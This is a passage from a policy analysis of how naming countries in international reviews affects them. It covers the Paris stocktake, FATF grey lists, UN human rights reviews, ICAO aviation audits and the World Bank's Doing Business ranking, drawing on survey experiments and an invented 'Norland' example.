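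They would also need a substitute for the missing comparison group, since the stocktake covered every country. Topics that the stocktake left out could serve this purpose. Negotiators discussed some measures that were not included in the final text, and pledges cover other subjects that the text barely mentions. If the stocktake influenced pledges, governments should have strengthened them more on the topics it included than on similar topics it left out.

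Suppose the share of governments with a quantified target rose from 30 to 55 per cent on the included topics and from 25 to 45 per cent on the others. These are gains of 25 and 20 percentage points. The stocktake's estimated effect would be the difference, 5 points, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would give 25.

Negotiators did not choose the topics at random, which weakens the comparison. They probably included what governments were already willing to do, which would make the stocktake look more effective than it was. Researchers could reduce this bias by comparing, for each government, only topics that it had supported in the negotiations. They could also check whether pledges on the two groups of topics had been changing at the same pace in earlier rounds. If pledges on the included topics were already changing faster, the 5 points might reflect that trend.

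To test the critics' claim about easy choices, the researchers would rank how difficult each topic is for each country before looking at the new pledges. Phasing down coal, for example, is hard for India and easy for Brazil. An effect only on easy topics would support the critics, while an effect that extended to difficult ones would support the defenders. If there were no effect on either, the stocktake would have given countries little more than terms to use in their pledges.

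Statistics alone would leave doubt about individual cases. Researchers could ask perhaps a dozen governments for cabinet papers and for drafts of their pledges from before and after December 2023. A target that rose between two drafts, with a memo citing the stocktake as the reason, would be far better evidence than a sentence in subsection 4c. Governments may refuse to release these documents, and those that agree may be the ones whose documents reflect well on them.

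The secretariat could run an experiment after the second stocktake ends in November 2028. It could send a randomly chosen half of the Parties a confidential briefing on what the collective findings imply for their own country, and send the rest theirs after the next pledges are in. This would measure what confidential country-specific information adds to the collective findings, but not the effect of the stocktake itself, because both halves would have the same collective outcome. With fewer than 200 Parties, the experiment could detect only a fairly large effect, and governments that received a briefing might share it with others. The Parties would also have to agree to the experiment, and some would probably resist.

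## Whether naming a country changes what it does

Researchers can't assign official findings to countries at random, so several have instead varied what citizens read about their own country. Their experiments test the first step in the case for country-specific findings, which is that voters put more pressure on a government once someone names it as falling short. It is much harder to observe whether that pressure then changes policy. The best evidence comes from finance, where an international body has listed countries with weak controls on money laundering since 2000.

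### Foreign criticism and American voters

Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, ran four survey experiments on the Paris Agreement with American adults, three in autumn 2018 and one in January 2021. In the first, 2,884 people read about a future US government that had joined the Agreement and pledged to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 25 per cent. Some then read that the government passed no new laws, others that its laws would cut emissions by 5 per cent, and others that its laws would achieve the full 25 per cent. Half the participants also read that many countries had said the US "should be ashamed of itself". All participants then gave their opinion of what the government had done.

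| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5 per cent | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25 per cent, as pledged | 73% | 70% |

Criticism made a large difference only when the government had kept part of its promise. Tingley and Tomz had expected this. Few people approve of a government that does nothing, so foreign critics can't lower its approval much further, and a government that keeps its pledge has a good answer to them. People are more ambivalent about a partly kept promise, so they are easier to sway. The government that cut emissions by 5 per cent delivered a fifth of its pledge, close to the quarter that Norland is on course to deliver in the invented methane agreement.

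Without criticism, a government that moved from the 5 per cent cut to the full 25 per cent gained 9 points of approval. When other countries criticized it only if it fell short, the gain was about 30 points. Criticism increased this incentive to comply fully among supporters of both parties, from 8 points to 32 among Democrats and from 7 to 22 among Republicans.

But criticism also made a small first step less rewarding. Moving from no action to a 5 per cent cut gained the government 47 points when nobody criticized it, but only 26 when other countries condemned it whether or not it made the cut. A government that thinks its full pledge is out of reach may see less reason to try. Reviewers could reduce this risk by reporting a country's progress along with its shortfall.

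In the second and third experiments, with 1,160 and 1,214 participants, the government answered its critics. When it apologized and promised to do more, the loss of approval for the 5 per cent cut shrank from 22 points to 8. When it told other countries they had no right to meddle, the loss shrank only to 16, and among Democrats this response backfired. An apology is easy to make, and Tingley and Tomz leave open how long the public would accept it from a government that then did nothing more. Regular reviews that compare each country's record with its previous promises would make it harder for a government to repeat the same apology.

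The fourth experiment, with 2,878 participants, varied who did the criticizing. Criticism lowered approval by between 13 and 16 points, whether it came from allies, non-allies or both.

These are potential effects, because participants had to read the criticism and many real voters would never hear of it. The wording was also harsher than most official findings would be. No participants read a collective finding for comparison, so the experiments can't show that naming the US works better than telling Americans that the world is off track.

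Publishing plain facts may put some pressure on a country even if nobody condemns it. Casler, Clark and Zucker (2024), in *Do Pledges Bind?*, asked Americans about a president whose policies would or would not meet the US climate pledge, in a scenario where no foreign government commented. Participants disapproved of missing the pledge, especially when they read that other countries were on course to meet theirs. This supports publishing "pledged 12, on course for 3" about Norland, and adding that 38 of the 50 Parties are keeping their pledges.

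It is less clear that politicians lose votes because of this disapproval. In another of their experiments, a candidate's position on the climate pledge was among the strongest predictors of how participants voted in general elections and in Democratic primaries. Republicans also disapproved of missing the pledge, but this did not affect their choice of candidate. Casler and colleagues also cite research in international law that finds only weak and inconsistent links between what the public wants and what governments do.

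### What people at the climate talks expect

UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can be Effective to Get Countries to Act* describes a survey published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023. David Victor, Emily Carlton, Astrid Dannenberg and Marcel Lumkowsky questioned more than 800 diplomats and scientists who had registered for the UN climate conferences, and 77 per cent agreed with using the Paris Agreement's reporting system to compare countries' efforts to cut emissions. The Parties have repeatedly avoided such comparisons in their collective texts, so many people in the process seem more open to them than governments are when they negotiate together.

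When asked about their home country, 57 per cent of respondents expected naming and shaming to substantially affect its climate policy. They know their own country's politics well, so their answers are more useful than guesses about foreign governments. But these are still predictions, and people who have spent years in the climate talks may overestimate how much the talks matter at home.

People who expected the largest effects from naming countries tended to come from democracies with good political institutions, a public concerned about climate change, and ambitious, credible pledges. European countries fit this description best. The researchers expect naming to work in the US too, but less well. They expect it to work least in countries without strong democratic institutions, including large emitters such as China.

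Naming would then have the most effect on the countries that seem to need it least. The researchers reply that even keen governments can slip, citing the energy crisis after Russia invaded Ukraine. European governments had reasons to return to coal, and public scrutiny plausibly helped keep them to their targets. The survey can't confirm this, but the argument fits the American experiments, in which criticism worked on a government that had started to comply.

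Most respondents wanted scientists and neutral bodies such as the UN to do the naming. Carlton doubts that these bodies are suited to it, because their job is to get countries to cooperate, and thinks campaign groups and the media do it more effectively. Official reviewers might therefore do better to publish clear facts about each country and leave the criticism to others.

### A bad grade can backfire

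Every year the US State Department grades countries on their efforts against human trafficking, from Tier 1 (best) to Tier 3 (worst). In 2021 it demoted Israel from Tier 1 to Tier 2. Efrat and Yair (2022) surveyed 1,135 Israelis that autumn for *International rankings and public opinion*. Some read about the real demotion and others about an invented one to Tier 3. A control group read only that the State Department had criticized Israel for not doing enough.

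Everyone read some American criticism, so the experiment isolates the effect of adding a grade. In the control group, 46 per cent wanted Israel to invest more in fighting trafficking, even at the expense of fighting other crimes. Support was 45 per cent among those who read about a Tier 2 grade, but only 37 per cent among those who read about Tier 3. Efrat and Yair had expected the low grade to raise support, especially since most Israelis regard the US as a friend.

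The 9-point drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057), but the backlash was significant in an analysis that controlled for age, religiosity and political views. Support recovered to 45 per cent when participants read that India, Nigeria and Kazakhstan were also in Tier 3. Efrat and Yair suggest that Israelis may have felt less singled out, or may have wanted to distance themselves from countries they did not see as their equals.

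Israeli officials reacted very differently when the State Department gave their country a real Tier 3 grade in 2001. They stepped up investigations, raided brothels and began helping victims. Efrat and Yair think officials are more sensitive than the public because a bad grade can damage their work and careers. They also cite Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons, who found across many countries that low grades pushed governments to make trafficking a crime. Surveys of voters can therefore miss a direct effect of grades on officials. Officials have also changed rules to climb other rankings, such as the World Bank's Doing Business index.

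The same researchers and a third colleague later ran a preregistered experiment, also in Israel, on human rights and environmental rankings. *Do international rankings affect public opinion?* (Cavari, Efrat and Yair, 2024) found that citizens respond selectively to rankings.

### Terman on defiance

Rochelle Terman, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, offers a broader explanation of backlash, drawn mostly from human rights. In an essay for Public Seminar, Terman argues that the effect of criticism depends on the relationship between critic and target. A government has reason to listen to an ally because it values the friendship. But it can dismiss a rival's criticism as an attack, and its voters may reward it for standing firm. Governments nevertheless criticize rivals more readily than allies, so shaming is most common where it is least likely to work.

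Terman's main example in the essay is a 2009 Ugandan bill against homosexuality, some versions of which included the death penalty. Western governments condemned it and suspended aid. Many Ugandans then came to see the bill as a symbol of national independence, and politicians gained support by championing it. According to Terman, President Museveni wanted something more moderate. He was in a difficult position because a leader who gives in to foreign pressure can lose legitimacy at home, as Terman explains to UChicago News. In the CISAC interview *State shaming often ineffective*, Terman says shaming is most likely to work when the target is a strong ally and both sides share the norm.

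Tingley and Tomz found no such advantage for allies, but participants may have taken "countries that were not US allies" to mean neutral countries rather than rivals. The topic of the criticism probably matters too. Keen (2025), reviewing Terman's book *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, reports that criticism of the US over human rights backfired among Americans, who generally supported such criticism until it was aimed at their own country.

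The reaction also depends on who hears the criticism. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, asked Chinese internet users whether they would choose to read an article about American criticism of China's early response to COVID-19. Less nationalist people were more likely to want to read it, and it had little effect on them. Among those who would not have chosen it, the article raised general support for the government but barely changed views of its handling of COVID-19.

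If this holds more widely, a backlash occurs only when a finding is publicized. A government that controls the news can keep a critical finding quiet, or spread it to people who will rally behind the government. Official reviewers can't prevent this, but they can make accusations of bias less plausible by asking every country the same questions on the same timetable. A regular review would cover allies and rivals alike, unlike the rival countries in Terman's work, which choose whom to criticize.

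### How the Financial Action Task Force lists a country

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. The Group of Seven (G7) industrialized countries created it in 1989, and its network now covers more than 200 jurisdictions.

Its findings start with a peer evaluation. Experts, many of them on loan from other international organizations, compare a country's laws with the FATF's standards and then visit the country to examine how the system works in practice. The country can comment on their draft and sometimes gets changes. FATF members discuss the report before it comes out. The evaluators decide whether a country's controls are good enough, whereas the expert reviewers under the Paris Agreement may not judge whether a pledge or policy is adequate. A new round of evaluations, whose first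 reports covered Belgium and Malaysia, puts more emphasis on results, according to FATF (2025).

Members use the evaluation to decide whether to put a country on one of two lists. Countries on the grey list, officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", have what FATF's *grey list* (2026) calls "strategic deficiencies" in their controls and have committed to correcting them within agreed timeframes.

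The black list contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. According to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), the FATF calls on governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to apply extra checks to dealings with Myanmar. Because the FATF also asks governments to act, any effect on these three countries can't be credited to naming alone.

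To leave the grey list, a country has to complete its action plan and show that the reforms work. *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list* (Tanti, 2026) reports that the FATF gave Monaco's reforms preliminary approval in June 2026, but that assessors still had to visit before the country could come off the list. On 30 October the FATF removed Monaco, along with Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

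Countries leave the FATF's grey list fairly often. Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa left in October 2025, and Algeria and Namibia followed in June 2026 after successful visits, according to FATF (2026). Kuwait and Papua New Guinea joined the list in February 2026. Leaving is not automatic. Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) report in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* that the FATF put Vietnam on notice for slow reform.

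### Did the lists change laws?

There is good evidence that governments respond to the lists. Efrat and Yair, citing earlier research, write that after the FATF listed Thailand, associations of bankers and industrialists there demanded new laws on money laundering and terrorist financing, and the government passed them. In research by Jason Sharman, another political scientist, an official compared the prospect of a listing to "a gun to the head". Governments also hire consultants to prepare for evaluations, which suggests that the threat of a listing can influence them before any country is named.

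New laws don't always change practice. Research on sub-Saharan Africa found that governments presented themselves as compliant while doing little about illicit money. In global field experiments, Sharman and two colleagues posed as deliberately suspicious customers and found many banks willing to serve them. Banks in the leading financial centres were among the worst offenders. A country can therefore satisfy part of an evaluation by passing laws that its banks do not follow.

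### The name, the banks and the fear of the banks

Julia Morse, a political scientist, thinks the lists work mainly through markets. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) argues that banks and investors use a list to identify risky countries and may then restrict those countries' access to capital, which gives governments a reason to comply. In a talk published by UCLA, Morse points out that the list is not itself a sanction, but that listed countries face payment delays and higher costs because banks react to it.

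Morse's statistics suggested that listing reduced cross-border bank lending to a country by about 14 per cent. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, questioned this explanation. In a later analysis, they showed that gaps in the data had reduced Morse's sample from 47 listed countries to ten.

| Data used | Observations (one country in one quarter) | Estimated change in lending while listed | Statistically significant? |
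|---|---|---|---|
| Morse's sample | 656 | About 14% lower | Yes |
| All countries with lending data, listed or not | 2,680 | 2–3% lower | No |
| Larger sample, with missing economic data estimated | 2,500 | About 5% higher | No |

They also looked at portfolio investment, foreign direct investment and World Bank aid, and found no systematic harm from listing either. They suggest that banks have better information than the FATF's lists. A bank may have dozens of other lists to consult and can pay specialist companies for risk profiles of individual clients, so the FATF's naming of a country adds little to what the bank knows.

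These results give little support to the idea that the grey list regularly drives capital away, but they don't prove that listing is harmless. An average can hide serious losses in a few countries, and slower or more expensive payments might not show up in total lending. Banks might also react to a critical evaluation before the listing, which would make the change afterwards look smaller.

Case-Ruchala and Nance think governments change their laws because of a widespread but mistaken belief that listing does great financial damage. If they are right, fear of how banks will respond can lead governments to act even when the banks don't respond. Officials may also dislike seeing their country on the list, as Israeli officials disliked Tier 3, and some listed countries face direct pressure. Nauru, for instance, complied after the FATF listed it, but it was also under a US embargo.

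Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing listed countries that rely heavily on foreign banks with listed countries that don't. Both groups should reform at a similar pace if officials are embarrassed at being listed, but the countries that rely on foreign banks should reform faster if governments fear losing access to finance. Both motives may be at work, but the difference in pace would show roughly how much the fear of losing finance adds.

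A climate review that copied the FATF's lists would probably not cause the same fear. Norland's finance minister might worry that a grey-listing would make foreign payments slower and more expensive. A finding that Norland was nine million tonnes short of its methane target would come with no request to banks, and few ministers would expect banks to respond. It would have to influence Norland through officials' pride, voters or other governments.

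### When naming has worked

Naming a country has the best record where its government has already accepted the standard and the finding specifies what to fix. Monaco knew which reforms would get it off the list. In Thailand, bankers and industrialists had their own reasons to demand new laws. Israeli officials in 2001 cared what the US government thought and could respond with police raids and help for victims. In each case, someone in the country had a motive to act and a practical way to do so.

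Norland would meet some of these conditions. It has a pledge of its own, has kept part of it, and could require repairs to its leaking gas pipelines. If its voters care about climate change, a factual finding might help those who want stronger policy. Criticism would be less likely to work if a rival state led it, if Norland had never accepted the goal, or if Norland got only a bottom grade with no explanation of how to improve. A country that had done nothing would be hard to influence even for a friendly critic, because its public would probably already disapprove of its inaction.

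### Have large powers been moved?

The FATF's record comes mostly from small and developing countries, although South Africa, Nigeria and Turkey have also been on its lists. According to the political scientist Daniel Drezner, Russian officials cited the wish to avoid the blacklist when they pushed for economic reform, so the threat has had some influence on a large power. But neither the US nor China has appeared on the current lists, and it is hard to see how the threat would work against the US, because much of the lists' force comes from the risk of losing access to American, British and European finance. A foreign bank can also turn away customers from Monaco far more easily than it can stop dealing with the United States.

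Most of the evidence on the largest powers concerns public opinion. In the experiments, American voters punished a half-kept climate pledge, but criticism over human rights backfired with them. In China, American criticism raised support for the government among the people least inclined to read such criticism. None of these experiments followed a large power long enough to show whether it changed its policy.

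American climate policy suggests that even strong public disapproval may not be enough to change what a government does. In the 2018 experiment, only 17 per cent of participants approved of a government that joined the Paris Agreement and then did nothing, even before any foreign criticism. Yet in January 2025 the US government gave notice that it would leave the Agreement. Voters weigh climate policy against many other issues, and a president answers most directly to the voters who elected him. In the same experiment, foreign criticism of the 5 per cent cut lowered approval by 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, so an administration that relied on Democratic votes would have had more support to lose.

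## Whether scoring drives states away or distorts the scores

Judging countries by name may lead governments to refuse to take part, or to stay and manipulate the result. Three official systems have run long enough to show how often either happens: the UN's human rights reviews, the International Civil Aviation Organization's safety audits and the World Bank's Doing Business ranking. The United States now refuses its human rights review, but almost no other government has done so, and participation in the safety audits rose while their results were becoming public. Governments cared so much about the World Bank's ranking, however, that it became unreliable.

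### How governments review one another's human rights

The UN created the Human Rights Council in 2006 to replace a commission that critics accused of condemning some countries and sparing others. In its Universal Periodic Review, the Council examines the human rights record of each of the 193 UN members roughly every four to five years. The government under review first reports on its own record. The UN's human rights office then adds a compilation of findings by UN bodies and a summary of submissions from outside groups.

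The government then sends a delegation to Geneva. According to the Associated Press's *The US to become first nation to fully shun a UN* (2026), the delegation can include a dozen or more officials, who present the report, take questions and hear recommendations from other countries' envoys. The government can support or "note" each recommendation, but it can't remove any from the record. The Council adopts the final report at a later session. The climate stocktake's rules exclude recommendations like these, which are addressed to a named country.

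Since 2008, governments have completed three rounds of U.N. human rights reviews and most of a fourth. In more than 500 reviews before November 2025, only Israel had failed to appear. It boycotted its 2013 review over what it called anti-Israel bias but took part nine months later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Skips U.N. Human Rights Review for Second Straight Year* (2026), which draws on NPR's reporting.

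Two governments have resisted in the current round. Nicaragua presented its report and heard recommendations, but then stopped cooperating before the Council could adopt the result. The Council has postponed that last step three times, according to a joint statement by campaign groups, ISHR's *Human Rights Council must urgently address persistent non-cooperation with the UPR* (2026). (ISHR is the International Service for Human Rights.)

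The United States has not appeared at all. Northeastern University School of Law's *United States Opts Out of Universal Periodic Review* (2025) notes that it announced its boycott in August 2025. It did not attend its review that November, and the same day the Council adopted a decision on "non-cooperation", which Raja (2025) describes in *Human Rights Council regrets US no-show at its human rights review*. The Council urged the US to return and moved the review to 10 November 2026, but the US stayed away again.

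Xinhua's *U.S. skips UN human rights review for second time* (2026) reports that the Council postponed the review until January 2027, but according to EconoTimes, UN officials put off a discussion of how to respond until early next year.

### Did the recommendations drive the United States away?

Country-specific findings are a poor explanation for the American boycott. During President Trump's first term, the US left the Council but kept taking part in the reviews, as the campaign group C-Fam points out in *U.S. Disengages from UN Human Rights System*. Since the day of his second inauguration, the US has also stopped contributing to reviews of other countries. If it had only feared being judged, it could have skipped its own review and kept questioning others.

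The State Department told the Associated Press that it gives the Council "no credibility", accusing it of anti-American rhetoric and of failing to condemn the worst violators. The US has also left the Paris Agreement, whose stocktake named no countries. Since it has abandoned reviews with and without country-specific findings, it probably had reasons for leaving other than being named.

Even so, a public session would have been uncomfortable for the American delegation, because governments had prepared questions about the death penalty and restrictions on abortion.

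The boycott also exposed a flaw in the procedure. The Council says a review can't go ahead if the country sends nobody, so a government can prevent any findings about itself by not attending. Rights groups wanted the Council to proceed anyway and hear evidence about the US. According to EconoTimes, UN insiders worry that doing so could encourage other governments to stay away, while other critics, quoted by the Associated Press, fear that the boycott itself will have that effect.

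The current rule seems the more dangerous of the two. A government that stays away loses only some goodwill if its review stops, but if the review goes ahead, it loses its chance to answer and so has a reason to attend. The Council could change the rule soon, because it must decide by its 64th session when to start the fifth round, and consultations on the process have begun.

### Do allies go easy on each other?

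Governments that take part can still distort the reviews by going easy on their partners. In *The Relational Politics of Shaming* (2018), Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten examined recommendations from the Universal Periodic Review and found that governments were more lenient towards their strategic partners. But governments were also more willing to accept a recommendation from a partner than a similar one from another government.

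Terman and Joshua Byun found in *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2022) that politics also affects which subjects governments raise with each other. Governments tend to confront adversaries about abuses that bear on a regime's power and legitimacy, and to raise safer subjects with friends.

A count of harsh recommendations would therefore partly measure how many allies a country has. If Norland's allies praised its methane policy while its rivals demanded pipeline inspections, the mix would depend heavily on who had asked to speak. The Council doesn't convert recommendations into a score, and readers can see which government made each one, so they can discount a rival's complaint or give more weight to an ally's.

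### Why governments accepted this for human rights and not for climate

Climate negotiators had this model available before Paris. In March 2015, van Asselt, Sælen and Pauw examined the Universal Periodic Review in *Assessment and Review under a 2015 Climate Change Agreement*, alongside four other procedures from outside the climate talks, including the International Monetary Fund's surveillance of national economies. They suggested reviewing pledges in advance, to help ensure that they were ambitious and fair, and periodically reviewing collective ambition. Governments adopted the collective review, but in Lima they had already rejected even dialogues about their pledges.

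One likely reason for the difference is that governments were comparing the reviews with different alternatives. Under the old human rights commission, a majority could single out a country for condemnation. Reviewing every country was fairer, and a government under criticism would later get to question its critics. In the climate talks, no similar body was singling out countries, so individual reviews would only have added scrutiny. The objectors in Lima also expected that scrutiny to be lopsided.

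In Geneva, a recommendation belongs to the government that makes it. The Council records it without endorsing it, so nobody has to negotiate the wording with the country concerned. The stocktake's final text, by contrast, needs consensus.

Human rights standards also apply to each state separately, so a delegate can ask a government to stop torturing prisoners without a formula for dividing a global total among 193 countries. A government may also "note" a recommendation and do nothing, so accepting the procedure is less of a burden than accepting the advice.

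The Parties to the Paris Agreement could borrow part of this format without changing the stocktake. They already question one another in the individual track, and they could also let each delegation record a recommendation in its own name. Norland's allies would probably give it gentle advice, but the request for pipeline inspections would be public and Norland would have to answer it.

### How aviation audits became public

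The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum standards for international flying and audits whether governments can enforce them. Blumenkron (2009), in *Implications of Transparency in the International Civil Aviation Organization's Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, traces how ICAO's members came to publish the results. ICAO began with voluntary, strictly confidential assessments. It completed 45 and found an alarming gap between governments' reported and actual compliance. In 1998 the members unanimously agreed to regular, mandatory audits, which started the next year.

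Fifty-three African states supported mandatory audits but wanted the findings kept confidential, while 41 states, most of them European, wanted ICAO to release more. ICAO's members agreed on "greater transparency" without defining it, then widened access to the findings in stages.

| Date of decision | What ICAO would release | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Analysis of findings by region and worldwide | Member governments |
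| 2002 | A summary of each country's audit | Member governments |
| 2004 | Each country's full audit report | Member governments |
| 2006 | A one-page chart or a longer report on each consenting country | The public |

ICAO therefore started with something close to a collective finding and took about five years to reach public findings on individual countries. Governments could see how others used the information before deciding whether to release more of it. The members also insisted that audit results be used only for safety, because some feared that competitors would exploit the results for commercial or political advantage.

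The process led to disputes about authority. The ICAO Council, which then had 33 member states, decided in 2002 to circulate the summaries. Michael Milde, an air law scholar, doubted that a body with less than 18 per cent of ICAO's members could bind the rest. Blumenkron replies that many states take turns on the Council through rotation agreements, and that these states and the sitting members together made up just over half of the membership.

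### From voluntary consent to a condition of the audit

At a conference in March 2006, the aviation chiefs of 153 states agreed to publish results on ICAO's website, according to *No room for complacency* (Kotaite, 2006). Assad Kotaite, a former president of the ICAO Council, had pushed for more openness. African governments at the conference had asked ICAO to send the reports only to other governments, and Latin American governments had warned about misuse.

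Each country still had to consent to the release. The conference set a deadline of 23 March 2008 and agreed that ICAO would publish the names of any countries that had not consented. The Flight Safety Foundation (2007) reported that 87 of the 189 members had consented by the end of 2006. Five days after the deadline, ICAO named six audited countries that had still not consented: Iran, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Sierra Leone, Swaziland and Zimbabwe. On 16 July it announced that every audited member had consented.

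The Paris Agreement's compliance committee has repeatedly deferred this kind of naming. ICAO named six governments for withholding consent, which required no judgement about how safe their aviation was. All six consented within four months. Blumenkron doesn't report what ICAO told them privately, so some might have agreed without the publicity, but it did not make them keep refusing.

By signing the audit agreement, a government now consents to ICAO publishing its results and marking any serious safety concern that the government fails to fix quickly. In April 2008, six countries had failed to resolve such concerns, and only other governments could find out which countries they were. ICAO still keeps its separate security audits confidential, because published weaknesses could help attackers.

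### What a published safety score covers

Travellers could easily misread the results, because a well-run airline can be based in a country with poor ones. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the auditors examine governments, not airlines or airports. They look at eight elements of a country's oversight, including its aviation laws, inspector training, licensing and ability to resolve safety problems.

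The 2006 compromise let each government choose how much to reveal. According to AeroSafety World (2008), the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, the one-page chart gives a whole number from 1 to 10 for each of the eight elements, with the world average beside it. A full report also contains the findings and the government's response. Indonesia published both, and its report ran to 272 pages. Indonesia had not effectively implemented 45 per cent of the requirements, compared with an average of 40 per cent for the 66 countries audited by then.

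By mid-2008, only 14 countries had posted a full report from the current round. Another 14 had posted just the chart, and 47 more had agreed to do so when it was ready. Australia, France, Sweden and the UK were among those that chose the chart, although they had released longer reports in the previous round. Governments don't explain their choices on the website, so it isn't clear whether they feared embarrassment. But the pattern suggests that getting every country to consent meant giving up a good deal of detail. The chart shows that a country is weak on surveillance, for instance, but not which inspections it failed to carry out.

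### Did countries refuse the audits?

Participation rose as publication approached. When the aviation chiefs met in March 2006, seven countries had not been audited. By July 2008 the number was four: Afghanistan, Burundi, Iraq and Somalia. War and insecurity explain those gaps better than fear of publicity does. The number of countries that had been audited but had submitted no plan to fix their problems fell from seven to one.

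Publication can't be given all the credit, because in 2005 ICAO had also adopted a procedure for reporting persistent offenders to the whole membership, and it offered help to countries that were struggling. Djibouti and Swaziland asked for assistance and then received an audit team. Still, these figures show that a large group of governments can object to publication in negotiations and take part once it happens. In the climate talks, similar objections are the main evidence that country-specific findings would drive governments away.

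Aviation also gives governments an unusually strong reason to stay. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO, countries must recognize one another's aircraft certificates and pilots' licences only if these meet the minimum standards. France's representative on the ICAO Council argued in 2004 that a country could therefore restrict access to its airspace, and said France had already acted against specific operators. A government that refused audits would give others grounds to doubt its certificates, and its airlines could lose routes. Norland would face no comparable risk if it left the methane agreement.

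ICAO has kept the programme going for more than 25 years. According to ICAO's own history of the programme, it required every member to host at least one audit in the round that ended in 2010, and it has monitored countries continuously since 2013. Countries now report progress online, and ICAO checks some of it through visits and document reviews. This reduces the burden of repeated audits but makes the programme depend more on how well ICAO verifies what governments report.

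### How governments climbed the Doing Business ranking

The World Bank published its first Doing Business report in 2003 and soon began to rank countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Its staff asked local lawyers, accountants and other experts how the rules would apply to a standard imaginary firm, usually in the country's largest city. They scored each country on topics such as starting a business, getting electricity and paying taxes, and combined the scores into a single rank out of about 190.

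Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found in *The Power of Ranking* (2019) that countries responded to being publicly ranked and that some reorganized parts of their bureaucracy to improve their position. In India, their main case study, the government made reaching the top 50 a goal, coordinated reforms across ministries and ranked the country's states in a similar way. India rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition.

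This is some of the strongest evidence that a country score can influence a large state, but a better rank didn't always mean a better business climate. In 2018, Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development, an American think tank, recalculated India's earlier results with a consistent method and concluded that changes in the Bank's method explained most of the rise up to then. For most of the years the ranking was published, a government could also concentrate on one or two cities, because the Bank didn't measure the rest of the country.

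The ranking measured rules more than practice. In *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (2015), Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the official time needed for steps such as getting a construction permit with what companies reported in surveys. The two were only weakly related. Many firms finished much faster than the rules implied, while others in the same country waited far longer. A government could shorten the official procedure without changing most companies' experience, much as some governments passed laws against money laundering that their banks then ignored.

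### The data scandal and the successor

Doing Business did not depend on governments volunteering, because the Bank could collect much of its information from private experts. A government that disliked its rank could not avoid being ranked by staying away, so it had a reason to lobby the Bank instead. An independent panel recommended in 2013 that the Bank drop the overall ranking and keep the underlying data, but the Bank kept the ranking.

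In 2020 the World Bank suspended its Doing Business report after staff raised concerns about irregular changes to the data. The Bank's review found problems affecting China in the 2018 edition, and Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. China should have ranked 85th instead of 78th. The law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank hired to investigate, reported in September 2021 that senior figures had pressured staff to improve China's result while the Bank was asking its member countries for more capital. The Bank's chief executive at the time denied wrongdoing. The Bank ended the report that month.

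The changes to China's data were small adjustments on a few topics, but they lifted its overall rank from 85th to 78th because many countries had similar scores. This makes an overall rank especially tempting to manipulate, since a minister can announce a rise of that size, while few newspapers would report a slightly higher score for legal rights in lending.

The successor, Business Ready, began in 2024 with 50 economies. It publishes scores for regulations, public services and how efficiently businesses can operate in practice, but not the overall rank that governments most wanted to change. The Bank combines experts' answers with surveys of companies, which makes it harder to gain points from rules that exist only on paper. It also publishes its methods and data in more detail so that outsiders can check the results. Governments can still lobby over individual scores, and journalists can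 still use them to build their own league tables.

### When the country writes its own target

Countries could also distort their climate scores without altering the data. In *The Paris Agreement's inherent tension between ambition and compliance* (2023), Tatjana Stankovic, Jon Hovi and Tora Skodvin argue that ambition and compliance are in tension. Ambitious pledges are harder to keep, so a country that wants a clean record can pledge less.

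The table shows how this could affect Norland's next pledge under the methane agreement. It assumes that a larger pledge makes the government try somewhat harder, but never hard enough to keep the pledge.

| Norland's next pledge (million tonnes) | Actual cut (million tonnes) | Share of pledge delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 12 | 6 | 50% |
| 20 | 8 | 40% |

A score based on compliance would rank these choices in exactly the wrong order. But if the reviewers scored the pledge alone, Norland could promise 50 million tonnes and worry about delivery later. *The Ambition Trap* (Tørstad, Hovi and colleagues, 2025) warns of a similar danger under the Paris Agreement. Because nobody can enforce the pledges, policymakers may promise more and more without the will or ability to deliver.

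Some countries already make easy pledges, even without official scores. *Sequencing climate change mitigation targets and policies*, a study published by the NewClimate Institute, identifies 11 countries that, when they submitted updated pledges, already had policies expected to bring their 2030 emissions below the level the new pledges allowed. These countries could have received full marks for compliance without doing anything new. Other governments raised their pledges and were then no longer on course to meet them, so they would have scored lower because they had raised their pledges.

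ICAO largely avoids this problem because its members write the standards together. A country can declare that its rules differ from a standard, but it can't lower the standard for its own audit. The climate reviewers have no common standard. They could publish the pledge, the actual cut and how the pledge had changed since the previous round, which would show whether Norland had kept its pledge by making it smaller. Any formula that combined these figures would need a weight for each, and governments would soon learn which one to improve.

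### Which features keep states in?

Equal treatment has the widest support in this evidence. Governments with very different records accept human rights reviews and aviation audits that apply to everyone. Equal treatment doesn't guarantee participation, since the US calls the Human Rights Council biased even though every other country faces the same review. But that accusation would be much easier to defend if the council chose which countries to review.

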